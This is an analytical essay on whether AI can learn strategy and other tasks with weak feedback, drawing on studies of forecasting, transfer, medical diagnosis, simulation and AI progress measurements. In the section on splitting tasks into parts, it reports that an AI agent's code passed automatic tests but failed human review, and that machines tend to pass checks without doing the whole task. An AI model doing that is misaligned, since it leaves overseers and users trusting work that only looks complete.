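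The Wall Street Journal data are about economic forecasts, so they don't show how often this happens with company strategy. But Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that selection for leadership, if it is biased, favours lucky risk takers over wise people, and that hindsight then makes both the leaders and other people trust the leaders' intuition more. If so, companies reward the wrong habit, which does more harm than giving no feedback. A model that learned strategy from articles about celebrated founders would pick up the same habit.

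Denrell and Fang's result is consistent with some bold successes coming from skill. In the example, a board could easily tell the two kinds of forecaster apart by counting their false alarms as well as their successes. This is harder to do with strategists, who may make only one or two bold bets in a career.

### Whether people can reason beyond the data

Good strategists may not need much feedback if they can reason about situations nobody has experienced. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that people form causal theories that go beyond the existing data, or even contradict them. These theories lead to experiments that produce new data. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. They see AI as largely imitative, predicting from past data.

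In the furniture example, a manager might believe that young Poles would rent furniture by the month, although no company has ever offered it. The manager can't test this belief against past sales, but could offer rentals in one town. If the idea depends on people moving often, the trial should succeed among students and fail among homeowners. A theory can therefore make a single trial much more informative, because it predicts a pattern instead of just a profit or a loss.

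Felin and Holweg also point out how little data people need to learn a language. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years. Language models of early 2024 trained on an estimated 13 trillion tokens, each roughly equivalent to a word. A child would need about 1.8 million years to hear that many. This striking difference in efficiency doesn't rule out a model reaching the same skill with more data.

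Felin develops the argument in Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues' *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), a published debate among strategy scholars and others. He asks readers to imagine a language model trained on every scientific text up to 1633, when Galileo was defending the idea that the Earth moves round the Sun. Felin says the model's output would be that the idea is wrong, because that was the view in the orthodox texts. But most scholars of the time would also have called it wrong. Galileo had looked through a telescope, so he had evidence missing from most of those texts.

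Galileo and the pioneers of flight are also the kind of example Denrell and Fang warn about, because people remember them for being right. Judging how well people reason beyond the data would also require counting the equally bold theories that failed.

Felin's business evidence is more useful. He cites a 2025 study by Bonelli of venture capitalists who had adopted machine learning and similar tools. They became better at predicting ordinary outcomes, but they favoured start-ups that resembled past successes and were less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, major successes. Investors who choose to adopt such tools may already differ from others, and a tool built on past deals is narrower than a general language model. Still, a fund can depend on one or two exceptional investments, so more accurate predictions do not necessarily make it more profitable.

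Felipe Csaszar replies in the same debate that people, too, learn only from past experience. He expects machines to find new strategies by searching millions of combinations and by having several models criticise each other's plans. Karim Lakhani adds that most strategy recombines existing ideas. Even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of research and failure. Lakhani thinks the fair comparison for machines is with real executives, who rarely reason about causes with much rigour either.

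The recent mathematical proofs partly support the replies. They show that AI systems can produce important arguments that nobody had written down before, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can only repeat or rearrange the past. But producing a proof doesn't require a correct theory of how customers or rivals will behave.

Csaszar also accepts much of the argument from verifier dependence. He says AI needs a clear measure of performance to learn from, and strategy has mostly lacked one. He proposes creating such measures, for example by having models predict the results of product launches or how share prices will react to companies' announcements. Share prices respond within minutes, but they reflect what investors think of a strategy, which may differ from how well it works.

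One possible test uses models that know nothing about events after a certain date. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained some on books and newspapers, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Felin says that such models only reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time, but he reports no comparison with people of the period. If a model with a 1930 cutoff proposed unpopular theories that proved right more often than those of dissenters in 1930, that would be evidence against his view. Csaszar's view would be weakened if models trained on his proposed measures got better at predicting ordinary launches but remained worse than people at spotting the rare ventures that bring in most of the money.

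### Testing AI on business decisions

The early tests measured agreement with experts. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) used material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition and found that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Allen and McDonald report that GPT-3.5's ratings of start-ups correlated at 0.52 with those of expert judges. A model that agrees with the judges can't tell which companies will succeed unless the judges can.

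Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested predictions against real outcomes. In the autumn of 2025 they chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so nobody could know the results. People and models read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which projects would raise more.

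Each of 19 models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects. A perfect ranking would have a rank correlation of 1, and random rankings would average 0.

| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
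| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | about 52% |

The models' lead over the managers is convincing (p = 0.001 for the best model). The best model's lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Choosing the top performer after seeing the results tends to overstate its skill, and this effect is larger with 19 models than with three investors. With only 30 projects, luck can also change the models' ranking, which may explain why Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, did better than Claude Opus 4.1.

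GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which left out the pictures. This kept the comparison equal, but an experienced investor might have learned something from seeing the product. The task was also much simpler than most strategy. Nobody had to act on a prediction or respond to a rival, and the results arrived within weeks. Still, most of these general-purpose models beat the managers even though the researchers had not trained them for the task, and that result is hard to reconcile with verifier dependence.

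AI may be less useful for advising strategists than for replacing them. In an experiment by Kanis and colleagues, summarised by the Academy of Management, managers who used AI under time pressure considered more factors and felt more overloaded with information, but their strategic foresight did not improve.

Allen and McDonald measured how well 34 models played Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation in which the player runs a battery company for eight years. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue at first, but its sales fall around the fourth year. A newer technology could replace it, but only after years of investment that reduces current profits. The player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget that is too small to fund everything. Large forecasting errors or repeated losses can get the player fired.

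The models had no training on the game, and Allen and McDonald disguised the company's details so that the models would not recognise it. The overall score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average of 249 MBA students. Later and generally more capable models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average.

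The later models concentrated too much on the old battery. GPT-5 and some of the others earned high total profits, so a score that gave profit more weight would have rated them higher. Players have to decide for themselves what to aim for, as real strategists often do. This is a problem for any verifier of strategy, because someone first has to decide what counts as success.

The simulator also reflects its designers' view that an established company should invest early, but not too heavily, in the technology that may replace its main product. They built it to teach this lesson, so a high score shows that a player can work it out in a simulation where it is true. *Mean Articulation Machines* suggests that language models excel at strategic tasks that depend on well-established, widely available knowledge. The game's lesson is among the best known in management, so it is surprising that leading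 models failed to act on it. Familiarity with the advice evidently does not ensure that a model will apply it when the costs come before the benefits.

The models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones. Neither test shows whether a real company would do better by letting AI make its decisions. An investor that backs hundreds of start-ups could find out by randomly giving some of them plans written by AI and the rest plans written by people. If one group's plans succeeded 50% of the time and the other's 30%, about 90 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But for market entries like the one in Poland, the results would take five years, and by then the models would be long out of date.

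## Gaining skill without direct feedback on the task

A company can't wait five years to learn whether an AI system gives good advice about entering Poland, and its managers can't open ten shops a hundred times for practice. Instead of learning from the results of such decisions, people and machines have to practise a different task that has better feedback, study what happened to others, rehearse in a simulation, or break the decision into parts they can check. Developers also use learned reward models and AI judges in place of a verifier, though these are only as good as the judgments they learned from.

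### Whether chess helps with anything else

Transfer is the use of skill gained on one task to do better at another. For example, some schools teach chess in the hope of improving children's mathematics.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2016) combined 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* On tests of mathematics, reading and general thinking, the children who learned chess gained about 0.34 standard deviations more than the comparison groups. But in most of the studies the comparison group got no new activity, and any interesting new activity may make children try harder.

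A year later, in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet looked at chess, music lessons and memory training together. In all three, the better-designed studies showed smaller benefits, and the benefit nearly vanished when the comparison group was also given an activity. In 2016, John Jerrim and colleagues had reported a trial of chess lessons involving 100 English primary schools. They found no effect on mathematics a year after the lessons.

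Simon's account of expertise implies that a chess master's skill won't carry over to negotiation, because the patterns the master has learned to recognise don't turn up there. Edward Thorndike argued in 1903 that transfer depends on "identical elements" in the two tasks. A tennis player, for example, can reuse footwork and timing in squash. Hogarth and colleagues note that Thorndike's condition is close to their own requirement that the learning and target settings match.

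Broad schooling transfers to other tasks better than any single game does. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by one to five points. School teaches a much wider range of skills than chess does, so its lessons share more elements with later tasks, including IQ tests.

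### Whether mathematics helps models with anything else

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open language models trained to reason. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had improved little in other subjects.

The reason seems to be how developers trained them. Huan and colleagues took one model, Qwen3-14B, and trained copies of it on mathematics alone. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions, while others made their own attempts and got rewards for right answers. The rewarded copies also improved at other kinds of task, but the copies trained to imitate solutions often got worse at things they could already do.

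Reward training reinforces the better attempts among those a model already produces, so it can leave most of the model's habits unchanged. Imitation pushes the model towards someone else's way of writing, and Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much more than reward training did.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a limit to this transfer. Models got better at mathematics, code and science after reinforcement learning in other subjects, but they improved much at logic puzzles, simulation problems and questions about tables only when trained on those tasks directly. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the models' pretraining data, which contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science and much less of the other three.

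If that is right, practice on checkable tasks might help with politics or negotiation, since people have written a great deal about both. This is only a guess, because both papers used fairly small models from 2025 and measured transfer on tests that researchers could score. A model that gets better at physics after practising algebra has shown more transfer than the chess pupils did, but physics and algebra have a lot in common. We also can't tell from the recent proofs of famous conjectures whether the same models have become better at diplomacy.

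### The case for breadth

David Epstein's *Range* (2019) popularised the distinction between kind and wicked environments. Epstein argues that early specialisation works well in kind fields such as golf and chess, where the same patterns recur, and that people with broad experience who can borrow ideas from elsewhere do better in wicked fields. The book opens by contrasting Tiger Woods, who held a golf club before he could talk, with Roger Federer, who tried many sports before settling on tennis.

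Tennis is an awkward example because the professional tennis player is Hogarth's model of someone in a *kind* environment. Hogarth uses this model in the questions he suggests people ask about their own intuitions, which Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* reproduces.

Some of the best later evidence for breadth also comes from sport. *What Makes a Champion?* (Güllich et al., 2022) combined 51 studies of athletes and found that world-class adults had practised more sports in childhood than national-class adults, had started their main sport later and had at first progressed more slowly. Selection could explain part of this, since a child who reaches the top despite a late start may be unusually talented. But if breadth does help in sport, where feedback is quick and accurate, the kind/wicked distinction doesn't determine when it helps.

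Epstein relies on Tetlock's study of long-range political forecasters for evidence from a truly wicked field. Forecasters who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. This is good evidence for open-minded thinking but weaker evidence for a varied career, because someone can spend 30 years studying one country and still consider many explanations for what its government does. Even the open-minded forecasters did worse than simple statistical models.

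Epstein wrote before capable chatbots existed and expected people to keep their advantage in breadth while machines took over narrow, repetitive fields. That expectation has aged badly, because no person has read as widely as a language model. If wicked fields reward breadth, models should be good at them, and if models turn out to be bad at them, breadth of reading wasn't the important thing.

### Learning from other people's outcomes

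The benefit of reading widely is clearest in medicine. If a disease strikes one person in 100,000 each year, a family doctor with 2,000 patients would expect to see fewer than one new case in a 40-year career, too few to learn to recognise it from experience. A country of 300 million people would have 3,000 new cases a year, and doctors write up some of them for others to read.

In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI compared its diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

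The system led the physicians by 47 points on the hard cases and 33 on the typical ones, as one would expect if its advantage came largely from reading about illnesses most doctors never see. Giving the physicians access to the same literature didn't close the gap, since a doctor has to suspect a disease before looking it up.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version of the test. OpenAI's o3, a general model, got 79% of the journal's cases right without any added diagnostic system. Microsoft's system raised that to as much as 86%, so most of the skill was already in the general model.

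These cases had known answers. Journals publish puzzling cases because somebody eventually solved them, so a reader who knows this can rule out that the patient has nothing much wrong or that the cause will never be found, both of which are common in emergency departments. In the 2025 version, a program also stood in for the patient's file. It gave out findings only on request and made up plausible results for tests that the original doctors had never ordered. Real patients give vaguer information than the program did, and they can get worse while they wait.

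The model still learned from feedback, but indirectly. The surgeon who operated on the patient and the pathologist who examined the tissue got the feedback and wrote down what they found. The model learned from their records, as medical students do, but from far more cases.

Learning from written accounts works better in fields where the right answer can be established afterward. Pathologists can determine what was wrong with a patient, but no laboratory test can show whether a merger was a mistake. The business literature therefore mostly records what people believed about their decisions, and a model trained on ten thousand such accounts will mostly learn conventional opinion.

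### Reasoning from cases

Commoncog, a publication about business expertise, recommends studying cases because general principles are a poor guide in fields where the same concept looks very different from one case to the next. "Competitive advantage", for example, might mean a patent at one company and a cheap lease at another, whereas a quadratic equation can be solved the same way every time. The recommendation draws on Cognitive Flexibility Theory, which came out of work on speeding up medical training and calls such fields ill-structured. Experts in these fields compare a new situation with pieces of several old ones.

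In a well-structured field, studying many solved examples would be a waste of time. Someone who wants to solve quadratic equations, for example, should learn the formula rather than study 500 solved ones.

Commoncog also distinguishes ill-structured fields from wicked environments. Diseases have reliable signs, yet emergency doctors seldom learn what happened to the patients they sent home or to another ward. Hospitals could fix much of that by forwarding the outcomes. Investing is far less structured than medicine, but an investor can still write down the reasons for each purchase at the time, so that hindsight doesn't distort them, and check them against the result two years later. Wicked environments are therefore partly the result of bad record-keeping, which people can improve.

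Knowing a relevant case helps only if it comes to mind. *Range* describes an experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but any ray strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of people think of this unaided. About 30% do if they first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads at once, and about half do if they also read a second story of the same kind. When the experimenter adds that the stories will help, 80% do.

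Many of the people who failed to solve the tumour problem had read the fortress story and didn't notice that it contained the answer. A model can search thousands of cases for anything useful, but it may pick ones that resemble the new case only on the surface, as the venture capitalists' software did when it favoured start-ups that looked like earlier successes. Commoncog offers no experiment that compares case-based learners with others, and it is hard to say how well either people or current models would find a useful analogy like the fortress story if nobody had supplied it.

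### Practising in a simulation

When there are too few relevant cases to learn from, it may be possible to generate more. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) tried this with probability puzzles that people usually get wrong. Participants with and without statistical training first answered from a written description, and could then run a simulation that showed them outcomes one at a time. A second experiment used the same approach with an investment decision based on a statistical analysis. After watching the outcomes, even participants with no statistical training gave accurate answers, and Hogarth and colleagues add that these participants were confident in their answers.

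One of the puzzles was the Monty Hall problem. A car is hidden behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with a goat behind it and offers a swap to the remaining door. Swapping wins two-thirds of the time, though most people feel sure it makes no difference. Someone who swapped in 100 simulated games would win about 67, enough to see that swapping wins more than half the time.

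A programmer who misunderstood the rules might write a version in which the host opens one of the other two doors at random and the program discards any game in which the car appears. The player would still see a chosen door, a goat and an offer to swap, just as in the real game, but swapping would win only half the time. After a million games the player would be certain that swapping is pointless, and would lose more often in the real game as a result.

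In a simulation for training strategists, the part most likely to be wrong is how rivals respond. Even if every price and wage in a business game is accurate, players can learn the wrong lesson because their simulated rivals never start a price war.

Hogarth and Soyer knew the correct rules, so their simulation passed on existing knowledge. A simulator can also produce new knowledge. The designers of AlphaGo Zero knew the rules of Go but not how to play as well as the program learned to. Both simulations required someone to know how each step leads to the next, which nobody knows for elections or wars. Klein's fire commanders rehearsed imaginary fires, but they could at least correct their expectations from time to time by seeing how real fires behaved.

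Persuasion may be easier to simulate than strategy, because language models are trained on so much of what people say when someone disagrees with them. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The simulated results correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and the correlation was no lower for unpublished studies that couldn't have been in the model's training data.

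Suppose a campaign writes 100 ads whose true effects vary with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, as in the 2020 contests below presidential level. If a simulator's predictions for those ads also correlated at 0.85 with their true effects, the ad it ranked highest would beat the average ad by about 1.1 points, a very large gain from some computing. But the 0.85 comes from comparing treatments across very different experiments, and telling apart 100 ads for the same candidate is probably much harder. At a correlation of 0.2, the gain would drop to a quarter of a point.

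People can use such a voter simulator too, but a machine can run it millions of times, and it will then also find ads that persuade only the simulated voters. Testing a few of the winning ads on real people would catch most of this problem.

### Splitting a task into parts

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman recalls improving the Israeli army's interview for combat recruits by breaking one overall judgment into separate ratings. Interviewers had been chatting with each recruit to form a general impression, which predicted almost nothing. Kahneman had them rate six traits one at a time, using factual questions such as how many jobs the recruit had held and how punctual he had been. Months later, the sum of the six ratings matched commanding officers' opinions much better than the old impressions had, though still far from perfectly. An overall hunch did about as well as the sum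 if the interviewer formed it after rating the traits.

Splitting a task into steps works best in mathematics, where an argument is sound if every step is. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in model-written solutions. A grader trained on those judgments picked out a correct solution to 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for one trained only on final answers.

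Few other tasks have this property. The non-profit evaluator METR (2025) gave an AI agent a small set of real programming jobs and reported that its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review. The tests checked whether the code did certain things, but a reviewer also cares whether the next programmer will be able to understand it, which none of the tests measured.

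Parts of a plan that each succeed when tested alone can also fail when combined. Suppose the furniture company runs a trial shop in Poland that makes €200,000 a year, exactly as its analysts forecast. At that rate, ten shops would make €2 million. But ten shops take customers from one another and prompt the local rival to cut prices, so each earns €220,000 less than the trial shop did, and the company loses €200,000 a year. No number of further single-shop trials would have revealed the problem.

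Ordinary errors also add up. If a plan has ten parts that all have to work, and each has an independent 95% chance of working, the plan has only about a 60% chance of succeeding.

Machines probably gain more than people do from splitting a task into parts that can be checked, because they can work through more small checks than a person would have the patience for. They are also more likely to pass the checks without doing the rest of what the task requires. Someone still has to judge the whole result, and splitting the task gives that person no more feedback on it.

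### Whether checkability explains uneven progress

If AI improves mainly on tasks where a computer can check the work, its performance on those tasks should be pulling ahead of its performance on others. The latest measurements somewhat fit this pattern, but less than one would expect from the headlines.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, or 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A speed-up measured mainly on tasks with clear answers can't show whether progress on other tasks is lagging.

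A second METR publication from later that month includes tasks that call for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a person, and the length of task that leading models can complete has been doubling about every four months. But when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

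There is a gap, but models have improved on the test-design tasks. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 rate "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. If AI skill depended strictly on verifiers, one would expect little improvement there. However, this is only one kind of task, and the ratings are human opinions. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, which makes it hard to settle whether AI is stuck on them.

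OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents handle the jobs its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of jobs that involved writing code to run and serve models.

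Checkability explains this gap poorly and, if anything, would lead us to expect the opposite. A computer can time serving code and compare its output with the old version's. Spotting that a training run is going wrong is closer to what Klein's nurses did, and there may be no agreed answer until later. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the weak spot as core software engineering, which is usually considered among the most verifiable kinds of work.

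Task length is a more obvious explanation. If writing serving code took six steps, each as hard as one monitoring job, agents would finish 0.79⁶ of the jobs, or 24%. This would almost exactly match the reported figure even if both kinds of job were equally easy to check.

I wouldn't rely too heavily on this calculation, because OpenAI's other figures don't fit it. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If doing a task twice as long were like succeeding at two shorter ones in a row, they would have completed about 21% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, but the estimate was 35%. Long tasks may not be just strings of short ones, or researchers may hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to manage it. OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the rise since March, when the two figures were 23% and 13%.

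Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The projected length of task that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times longer than OpenAI's data imply and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks, but it describes METR's as easier and more verifiable, so the comparison doesn't show whether ease or verifiability matters.

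Real jobs also depend on unwritten knowledge, such as why a colleague built a system in an odd way. A new employee would struggle with that too, even if the finished code were easy to test. OpenAI could isolate the effect of checkability by comparing tasks that take people equally long and need equally little inside knowledge, but differ in whether a computer can score the result. It presumably has enough records to try this.
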